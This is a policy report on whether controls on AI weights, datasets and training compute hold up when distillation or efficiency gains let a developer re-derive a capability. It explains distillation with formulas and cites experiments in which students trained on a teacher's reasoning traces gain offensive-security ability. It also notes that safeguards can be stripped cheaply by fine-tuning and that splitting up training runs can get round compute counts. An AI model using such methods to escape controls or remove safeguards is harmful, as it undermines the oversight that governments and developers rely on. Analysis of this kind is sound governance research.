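# Controls on AI weights, datasets and compute when capabilities can be re-derived

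## The controls in question and the objects they attach to

Governments and AI companies restrict who may build, hold or run the most powerful AI systems, and many of these restrictions attach to an object. An export rule names a particular model, a statute puts duties on any company whose training run passes a certain size, and engineers strip dangerous material out of a dataset before training starts. In each case the object is a proxy for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. But a developer can sometimes produce the same ability in a new object that the restriction does not cover, which this report calls re-derivation. How much re-derivation matters depends on how developers make models and on what each rule attaches to.

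### From raw text to a product

A hypothetical company wants to build a general-purpose language model called Larch. It begins with training data, mostly text from across the internet. Staff clean the text, delete duplicates and filter out material they do not want the model to learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, lists several purposes for this work, including protecting privacy and removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The resulting dataset is a collection of files that someone can copy, edit or lock away.

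Pre-training, the long first stage of learning, comes next. Larch is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. At first the weights are more or less random and Larch produces gibberish. The training software feeds it text, Larch predicts what comes next, and after each error the software adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After trillions of words, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights can run Larch and modify it.

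Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. If Larch's maker runs ten thousand of them for ten weeks, the total is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A real run would take longer to reach that total because chips seldom reach their rated speed. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, which they call optimistic, that much compute costs around $13 million, excluding salaries and test runs.

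Larch can now continue any piece of text, but it is poor at answering questions, so the company trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset of good answers and solved problems. This step is called fine-tuning, and another firm could later use it to turn Larch into a specialist, for instance by training it on a large set of X-ray images. People used to write most of the fine-tuning examples, but models increasingly generate them. Training data that comes from a model instead of from people or measurements is called synthetic data.

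Larch is also expensive to run, and the company wants a cheaper version. It collects Larch's answers to a large number of questions and trains a small model, Larch Mini, to imitate them. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. The teacher's answers are synthetic data, so the terms "distillation" and "synthetic data" overlap. Larch Mini has its own weights file, and the company didn't need to copy Larch's file to make it.

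Finally, the company deploys Larch in a product with a chat window and a filter that blocks harmful requests. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as the leading American laboratories have traditionally done, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). Or it can publish the weights, which makes Larch an open-weight model that anyone may download. Once the weights are published, the company cannot recall them, and users can run them where nobody monitors their use.

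### What counts as an artifact-based control

By this point Larch's maker has a dataset, the records of a training run and a file of weights. Each is an artifact, a particular object made or used in building an AI system. An artifact-based control is a rule or safeguard triggered by an identified object or by how that object was made. The definition includes how an object was made so that it covers compute thresholds, which depend on the amount of compute used to train a model rather than on a particular file. An inspector can determine whether an artifact-based control applies from the object's identity or how it was made, without knowing what the model can do.

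*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a striking example of a control on weights. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. According to Anthropic, the government feared that users could get around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic's other models stayed available (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The department withdrew the requirement on June 30 in a letter that again named the models, quoted in Cybersecurity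 News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The requirement was unusual for an export rule because it affected customers who only used the models over the internet and never held the weights. Security rules instead cover the weights file itself. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires the makers of the largest models to protect them and the machines that hold them, because someone who stole the weights could run the model unobserved and remove its safeguards.

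The filtering that Larch's staff did before training is a voluntary control on a dataset, meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Governments have also written rules that depend on the type of data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, because a fairly small model can be dangerous if it has learned from the right data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers reversed its goal to seek the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents.

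Training runs have the best-known control of the three. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless shown otherwise. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Larch, at 1.9 × 10²⁵, would exceed this threshold but would have fallen well below the general threshold in Biden's order, which President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025. Both thresholds are meant to stop developers from releasing models with dangerous abilities that nobody has looked for.

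Export rules on AI chips are closely related to compute thresholds, but they govern who can get computing power rather than what a developer does with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an extension of these rules to chips that customers use remotely.

### One model under four kinds of rule

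Besides an artifact, a lawmaker can attach a rule to a capability, a developer or a use, and Larch could fall under any of these kinds of rule.

Under the artifact rule, Larch's maker has duties because Larch's training run took more than 10²⁵ operations. An official could check this from the company's records without running Larch.

A capability-based control is triggered by what a system can do, regardless of how it was made. Suppose testers measure how much Larch helps people with no training in biology to plan dangerous laboratory work. If it helps them beyond an agreed level, the company has to add safeguards or hold back the release, however little Larch cost to train. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have adopted voluntary policies in which the protective measures depend on the abilities a model shows. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold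 if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

Rules on developers attach to the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample statutory wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The law would cover Larch's maker if it spent that much, regardless of the $13 million computing bill for Larch. The duties could then extend past Larch to the company's unreleased experiments, its vetting of new employees and its protection of research secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already treats many banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly, while it examines medicines one product at a time.

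Use is the most familiar of the four. Under House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, a large employer that used Larch to decide whom to hire would have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment. The employer would have had no such duty if it used Larch only to summarise meeting minutes. Such a rule can apply to a business that has never trained a model. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, complains that calls for AI regulation often conflate the use of AI systems at home with the development of more capable ones around the world.

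Actual laws mix these types. The EU AI Act, for example, contains artifact, capability and use rules. Each rule can be classified by its trigger, the fact that makes it apply, regardless of what it then requires. A compute threshold is still an artifact-based control even when the first duty it imposes is to test the model's capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a similar hybrid, in which a feature of a model triggers the law, which then governs the developer's conduct as a whole.

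### Why regulators chose artifacts

People proposed compute thresholds as an indirect measure of risk, not because they thought a number of operations was dangerous in itself. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, which tend to mean more capability, which tends to mean more risk. Each correlation is loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy". In 2024 they still judged it the most suitable measure available, mostly for practical reasons.

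Compute is easy to count. An engineer can calculate it as a single number from the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours they ran, and the result is comparable across different hardware. The industry has no agreed standard for measuring compute, but Heim and Koessler do not think this matters much, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and small differences in method are negligible by comparison.

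Large training runs are also hard to hide. They need buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and the companies that rent out the chips already record customers' usage to bill them. The usual case for governing compute, as Ansari (2026) summarises it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that outsiders can detect it, governments can deny people access to it, and anyone can quantify it. This case is weaker for datasets and weights. Their owners can guard them on the machines that store them, but outsiders have far more difficulty telling what they contain or who has copies. Even the lower threshold for biological models would have faced this problem, since it may be technically hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

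Timing probably mattered most. A developer has to estimate the compute for a big run months ahead to budget for it, so Larch's maker would know before training began that the run would cross 10²⁵, and could have guards and network security in place from the first day. Regulators also gain time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how, in the years when bigger runs reliably gave better models, officials could track chips and energy to see which companies were scaling up, predict roughly how capable the next model would be and prepare for it. A capability test can't give this warning because it requires a model to test. Testers can also show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

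Thresholds also determine who has to comply. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that a threshold set at the level of the most expensive models automatically exempts smaller developers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, made this exemption explicit by covering a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million.

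Much of this describes what regulators could check, but they have been checking less. Ansari notes that the thresholds in Europe and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them.

Regulators in other fields use rough numbers similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the US Environmental Protection Agency begins a full ecological risk assessment only once a contaminant passes a set concentration. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as the same kind of first filter. Crossing 10²⁵ would trigger an examination of Larch, and the safeguards its maker has to add would depend on the results.

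## The argument that such controls fail, premise by premise

A compute threshold works as a first filter only as long as dangerous models keep crossing it. In spring 2024 Dean Ball, who later co-wrote a proposal to regulate companies instead of models, argued that smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities without crossing it. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that compute is a cost and businesses like to cut costs. A law can use a bank's size as a trigger because banks generally want to grow, but an AI company that can get the same results from less compute will do so whether or not a law exists. Ball pointed to a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4, then a year old, with roughly one eighteenth as many weights.

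Other writers have since made similar complaints about controls on weights. Judging whether re-derivation defeats a control is easier once we have defined re-derivation and decided when two systems have the same capability.

### What counts as re-derivation

A rival company that wants the capabilities of Larch, the hypothetical model from the previous section, could steal its weights. A law that names Larch would still apply to the stolen copy, even if it was hard to enforce. If Larch's maker had published the weights, the rival could lawfully download and fine-tune them to make a modified copy. The rival could also build a comparable model through independent discovery, using its own data and research and never using Larch.

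Re-derivation differs from all of these because the rival builds a new artifact with the same capability, using the controlled one for help but not copying it. The clearest example is distilling Larch into the rival's own model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft and that distillation gets around those defences. Trade secret law is not much help either. The Institute for Law & AI points out that distillation typically relies on outputs anyone with an account can get, so it is hard to argue that the distiller has taken a secret.

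The same act can fall into two categories, depending on which model the law controls. If the rival downloads Birch, a permitted open-weight model, and fine-tunes it on Larch's answers, it has modified a lawful copy of Birch and re-derived a capability of Larch. The distinction between re-derivation and independent discovery matters mostly for remedies. Larch's maker can close a distiller's account, and a legislature can extend a rule to models that descend from Larch, but neither step affects a developer who never used Larch.

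### When two systems have the same capability

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (displaying it). A poor test score may therefore mean only that the testers did not get the model to show what it could do.

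"Reliably" has to be defined with a number. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which a model tries each of ten tasks four times. One version solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none, so it passes 60% of the time. A second version solves nine of the tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four. It could also pass 60% of the time, yet it can do at least three tasks that the first never solves. The second version is more useful to a criminal who can check the results and try again, but it may be worse for someone who gets only one attempt.

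The computation used to run a model matters as well, because a model can often do better if it uses more computation on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a compute threshold might match models above it this way, although the gains can level off. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can typically replace a hundredfold difference in training compute. Someone who needs a single answer might accept that increase, but a company serving millions of customers could not.

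For the purposes of the argument, then, two systems have the same capability if both can do a stated class of tasks, at a stated reliability, within a stated cost. This is stricter than the usual target of distillation, which *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) writes as

E[d(S(x), T(x))] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

Here T is the teacher, S is the student, d measures how far apart their answers are, and D is the range of questions used to compare them. The formula requires the average difference to be at most a small amount, ε. If D is mostly school homework, a student can meet this target even if it can't answer any virology questions. A claim that a student "matches" its teacher therefore means little unless we know which questions were used.

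### The four premises and their weak points

With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Harm depends on what a system can do, not on the artifact that carries the capability.
2. The same capability can exist in artifacts outside the control's definition.
3. Making such an artifact is much cheaper than making the first one.
4. The control does not follow the capability into the new artifact.

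So the control's hold on the capability lapses.

The first premise is right that capability matters to harm, since nobody can use a model to do something it can't do, but its claim that the artifact doesn't matter is doubtful. If one model runs only on its maker's servers and an equally capable one is free to download, the first model's maker can watch for abuse and withdraw it, but nobody can do that for downloaded copies of the second. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also argues that two equally capable models can warrant different release policies, for instance if people can easily get a substitute for one but not the other. Goemans (2026) adds that some gains in capability come from outside the model, such as better surrounding software or access to restricted biological data.

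The argument can still be made with a weaker premise, that capability is necessary for harm. But a control could then still reduce harm after the capability has appeared elsewhere, if the version elsewhere is harder to get or use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists as an open question whether capability predicts harm better than the form of release does. Records of misuse for equally capable models, some downloadable and some not, would help answer it.

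Heim and Koessler give the best reason to doubt that the capability can exist outside the control. They argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because, with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. They accept that better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but regard this as natural progress rather than evasion. I doubt that distinction would reassure a regulator, since a dangerous model is no safer when progress, rather than evasion, brings it below the threshold.

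The condition about a given algorithm also leaves out distillation, which changes what the model learns from. Ball and Ramakrishnan give OpenAI's small model o3-mini as a counterexample, which was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They note that it matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, and that OpenAI released it only a few months after o1. That supports the premise for mathematics and coding but not for biology. To settle whether the premise holds for a dangerous capability, testers would have to compare the controlled and uncontrolled models on the dangerous tasks themselves, with questions that neither model saw in training.

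Costs certainly fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training a model to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But computing costs exclude failed attempts and the people who know what to try. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), which is critical of access restrictions, reports that a system scored nine out of nine on a test of offensive hacking with assistance that experts took months to design, and zero out of nine when it worked autonomously. A re-derivation can also be cheaper than the original and still be unaffordable. If the first model cost $100 million and re-deriving it costs a tenth as much, the remaining $10 million would stop most lone criminals but hardly any governments. It would be useful to compare the full cost of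 a successful re-derivation, including failures, with the budgets of the people the control is meant to stop.

The last premise depends partly on how a law is drafted, so a legislature can try to make it false. California's vetoed SB 1047 also covered "derivatives" of a covered model, such as fine-tuned copies. According to the wording that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, however, every derivative began as a copy of the covered model. A distilled student has its own weights, so it would not have been covered unless its own training run crossed the threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that amendments in March 2026 removed the provision. Another option is to change how regulators count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teacher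 models used for distillation, which would add Larch's 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations to Larch Mini's total.

Rules of this kind need a stopping point. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, trains a small model with that design, and then uses it to discover another. If the law covers every later model, it may eventually cover most of the industry. Developers can avoid a law that stops after one generation by moving to the next. Regulators would also have to find out which teacher a student learned from. Whether this premise holds will depend largely on whether they can do that and then enforce the rules against the distiller.

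### Twins on either side of a threshold

Suppose another company trains a model called Cedar with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Cedar gives the same answer as Larch to every question, at the same running cost, so the two have the same capabilities under the definition above. Yet the EU AI Act presumes that Larch poses systemic risk but not that Cedar does.

Maldonado objects that "models with identical capabilities may be subject to different rules". Pistillo and Villalobos also want the law to treat equally capable models the same, but they would repair compute thresholds rather than abandon them.

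A defender of thresholds can reply that nobody knows the two models are equally capable until someone tests them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many startups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that predictably pose no risk. On this view, the threshold is a filter that missed Cedar, but it is still worthwhile if it misses few models like it. The Commission could still designate Cedar, and Larch's maker could try to rebut the presumption, but both steps require evidence about capability, so the threshold only postpones the need to measure it.

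An earlier draft of SB 1047 tried to avoid the problem by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10²⁶ operations. That would have covered some later models that reached the same performance with less compute, but a developer would have had to judge whether its model qualified. Transformer calls this sort of clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it.

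### A model that changes one step at a time

Plutarch describes how the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they decayed, and philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) applies the puzzle to neural networks. If a company fine-tuned Larch in a hundred small rounds until every weight differed from the original, would the result still be Larch?

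The model stops being "Larch" after the first round if the name means an exact file, but it is still "Larch" after all hundred rounds if the name covers anything descended from the original weights. Full fine-tuning can adjust nearly every weight slightly in a single step, so the moment when the last weight changes has no special importance. Neither definition determines what the model can do, since the company might have taught it to design toxins or trained it so heavily on poetry that it lost its knowledge of chemistry.

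Descent is at least partly traceable in this case. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares models' weights and gives related pairs a score close to 1. Copies of the small language model GPT-2 scored 0.98 after a full pass of fine-tuning, though one pass is a much milder test than a hundred rounds. *modelDNA* (2026) counts at least ten papers in which signs of descent survive fine-tuning and other changes. But *Training Leaves Traces* classifies distilled students as unrelated to their teachers because they don't inherit the teacher's weights. A weight-based test could therefore link the heavily altered Larch to its ancestor but miss a student that had copied Larch's most dangerous ability.

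A developer could also disguise a large training run as a series of small ones. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding fine-tuning to a model's compute total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or over many, so twenty rounds of 1% each would count. They derive the figure from a scaling law, an observed relationship between compute and prediction error. Reducing the error by 2%, which they take as the smallest reliable sign of improvement, requires about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). The rule would stop developers from splitting up runs to avoid the count, but it would do little about a short round of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards.

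### Three meanings of "fail"

The four premises do not specify when a control's hold "lapses" or for whom, so the conclusion could mean several things. A control might never bind, because the capability is already available outside it or because it never covered the dangerous step. It might bind only until someone re-derives the capability. Or it might bind some actors and not others. People who appear to disagree about whether controls fail often mean different things by "fail".

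Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes closest to saying that some controls never bind. EU guidelines place a provider's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the modification uses enough compute to count as significant. Removing safeguards takes very little compute, so the most dangerous changes fall outside the rule. Gomes sees a "mismatch between the object being controlled" and the technical layer where control would have to work. He also makes the stronger claim that restricting open-weight models without offering supervised alternatives pushes users towards providers and hardware that nobody monitors.

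His evidence for that stronger claim is mixed. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. This shows people evading a control, but they would have had no reason to smuggle if the control had no effect. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but evasion of workplace bans is weak evidence of what happens when a government restricts weights.

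Most of the other critics think controls can work for a limited time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models, whatever they can do, and controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive, so governments can keep track of the few companies that build them. A fixed capability gets cheaper after it first appears, and often within a couple of years it needs only a laptop with a good gaming chip instead of a world-class computing cluster. Toner would use this interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most, but they measure the time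 until a capability is publicly available, including through paid access, rather than until it runs on a laptop.

Even a temporary control can matter to the company it restricts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

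People disagree about the third meaning depending on which attackers they worry about. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concedes that restrictions may stop the typical attacker, who lacks the expertise to build good tools around a weaker model. But it argues that policymakers worry mainly about state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who have that expertise, and that anyone can use such tools once someone publishes them. This argument is persuasive for espionage but weaker for biological terrorism, where much of the worry is about novices.

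Heim and Koessler accept much of the argument but reject its conclusion. They agree that efficiency gains weaken compute as a proxy and that some low-compute models could be dangerous. But they want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter, which can work reasonably well even if it misses some models. This defence does not extend to export bans or rules about guarding weights, because those controls are meant to prevent someone from getting a capability, and a re-derived copy defeats that purpose as thoroughly as a stolen one.

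## Distillation: how a model's outputs carry its capabilities

Distilling Larch gives a rival only what a student model can learn from Larch's outputs, whereas stealing Larch's weights would give the rival all of its abilities at once. How much the student learns depends on which outputs the rival can get, which questions it asks and what the student could already do.

Researchers developed distillation to save money, long before anyone worried about competitors copying models. According to a short history by AI Engineer, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained compact networks in 2006 on examples that a large group of models had labelled, because the group took too much storage and time to run. Companies still distil their own models for this reason, as Larch's maker did with Larch Mini. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded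 by several leading AI companies, describes the transfer as happening "with minimal performance loss", but in experiments the loss has ranged from slight to nearly total.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose Larch is given "The ambulance took her to the" and scores "hospital" 5, "clinic" 3 and "airport" −1. If those three words were its whole vocabulary, the standard conversion would give "hospital" 88%, "clinic" 12% and "airport" 0.2%.

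Ordinary training text contains only the word its writer chose. If that word was "hospital", the text gives a student no reason to prefer "clinic" to "airport". Larch's probabilities show that "clinic" is a reasonable choice and "airport" a strange one. The same is true of images. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that when a teacher gives several labels a high probability, the image may lie close to the boundary between them, which the correct label alone would not reveal.

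Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one option, which hides these differences. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, dealt with this by softening the probabilities with a number called the temperature, written here as τ:

p_k(τ) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here s_k is the score of word k. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. At a temperature of 4, Larch's become 55%, 33% and 12%, so the less likely words have more influence on what the student learns. The distiller softens the student's probabilities in the same way and adjusts its weights to reduce

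L = α · H(y, p^S(1)) + (1 − α) · τ² · H(p^T(τ), p^S(τ))

where p^T and p^S are the probabilities of the teacher and the student, and y is the correct word. H(a, b) = −Σ_k a_k log b_k is the cross-entropy, which for a given a is lowest when b matches it. The first term rewards the student for predicting the correct word and the other rewards it for matching the teacher, with α setting the balance. Softening shrinks the teacher's influence on the student's weights by a factor of roughly τ², so the formula multiplies it back. Without that correction, the teacher's term would count about a sixteenth as much at a temperature of 4.

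A small student model usually can't match its teacher exactly. Hinton and colleagues found that giving the correct answer a little weight in training helps, because the student then errs toward that answer.

### Learning from text alone

Larch's maker can read off all of these probabilities. A customer who pays for Larch's answers usually gets only the text, but can still train a student to predict that text one word at a time:

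L = −Σ_t log S(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), with y drawn from T(x)

In this formula, x is the question, y_t is the t-th word of the teacher's answer, and S(…) is the probability the student gives that word after reading everything before it. This is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning, so a distiller needs no special software. Kim and Rush introduced the approach in 2016 for machine translation, training students on complete sentences produced by the teacher.

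Text carries the same information as the probabilities, but it takes many answers to recover it. If a customer asked Larch to finish the ambulance sentence a thousand times, about 880 answers would end in "hospital", 120 in "clinic" and one or two in "airport". A student trained on all of them would learn nearly the same probabilities that an employee of Larch's maker could have read directly. Hiding the probabilities therefore doesn't prevent distillation, but it makes it more expensive because the customer pays for every answer.

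Another drawback of training only on the teacher's text is that the student, once it works alone, makes mistakes the teacher never made and has had no practice in recovering from them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher then gives its probabilities for each word. *Hugging Face's Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) compares this with reinforcement learning, in which a model typically receives a single reward for a whole attempt at a task. Feedback on every word makes training much faster. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models report that it took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Nvidia used on-policy distillation with more than ten specialised teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra.

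On-policy distillation requires the teacher model's probabilities for text it did not write. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can get these, but most customers of a paid service can't. Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them.

### Why a worked solution teaches more than an answer

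Suppose a student model is trained on the problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. If the training example contains only the answer, 47, the student can reduce its loss by memorising the number. A worked solution would show that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5, but that both counts include the 6 multiples of 15, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The loss then has a term for every word of the explanation, including the step of subtracting the overlap, which works in many other problems.

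The solution also splits the work into steps the student can manage. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so a student that has to write "47" immediately must do the whole calculation at once. If it writes "33" and "20" first, it can use them in the next step. A reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, often includes false starts, checks and decisions to give up on an approach, which a textbook solution leaves out. This is why distillers especially want traces, and why OpenAI shows its users only summaries of them.

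Some words in a trace are more useful for training than others. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two large teachers write about 283,000 correct traces each, then used other models to shorten them to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length. Training on the short versions took 12% to 30% as many tokens but gave somewhat lower accuracy. A distiller with a small budget might accept that loss, especially since long traces also teach student models to be wordy.

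### From copied style to copied ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports early attempts to copy ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models on its answers. The fine-tuned models picked up ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better than before, and hired raters often scored their answers as highly as ChatGPT's. But they had barely improved at factual questions, coding or problem solving, and more imitation data did little to help. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a strong base model (the model before fine-tuning), but that if two companies had equally good base models, either could cheaply copy the other's persona.

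Style still transfers easily. Lambert explains that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, because a student model reproduces phrases that appear regularly in its training text.

By 2025 distillers were also copying ability, at least in mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 that January, along with six student models it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 filtered examples, without any reinforcement learning. One of them, built on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, compared with 79.8% for R1. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher, reached only 47%. The newsletter The Sequence calls the students "the single most important reasoning-distillation result of the decade".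 It notes that they were trained by plain imitation of the teacher's text, a method its earlier instalments had described as the wrong tool.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) needed far less data in *s1*. They fine-tuned another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

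The new training sets contained reasoning traces, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had mostly used ordinary chat answers in 2023. The students were also much stronger before distillation. Pre-training used about a trillion tokens for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model, one of the 2023 students, and up to 18 trillion for the Qwen models of 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their thousand examples mainly activated reasoning that the student had already learned in pre-training.

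The newer projects also concentrated on subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and throw out bad examples, instead of trying to copy everything ChatGPT could do. Gudibande and colleagues had already seen signs that this narrower approach would work. When they trained student models on questions resembling those of a single test of factual knowledge, the models closed much of the gap to ChatGPT on that test. So the 2023 result is weak evidence that distillation can't copy a narrow but dangerous skill.

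These changes all happened at once, so we can't tell from the 2025 results how much the traces themselves contributed. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to isolating that contribution.

### Full traces against summaries

Both experiments gave some students a teacher's full reasoning and others only a summary. In October 2026, as part of the work behind *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic tested students of its model Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems.

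Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% on the same test, according to the software company Vellum. If the test conditions were comparable, the students with summaries finished about 17 points behind their teacher and the students with full traces about 8 points behind, so the full traces roughly halved the gap. But 71.8% is still a high score for students that weren't trained on the teacher's actual reasoning, and it seems at odds with Lambert's view that data without the real reasoning would be very hard to train on. How much these students learned from the summaries depends on what they scored before training, and if they started at 70%, they learned very little.

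OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a comparison in cybersecurity, where the transfer matters more directly for safety. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the exact traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning and tested them on the security test SEC-bench Pro and on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. The scores below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

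| Test and condition | Student given summaries | Student given exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, small budget | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
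| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The budget is the amount of text a student may produce while working, measured in tokens as weighted by OpenAI. The largest budget was about 520,000 tokens and the small one about 16,000. With a large budget, the student given exact traces did better on both tests than the student given summaries, before and after reinforcement learning. With the small budget it did worse, probably because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

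The previous section's definition of capability includes a stated cost, and under that definition the exact traces therefore gave the student an advantage only at a high running cost. An attacker who wants to break into one valuable target and can afford to let the model run could still use that advantage.

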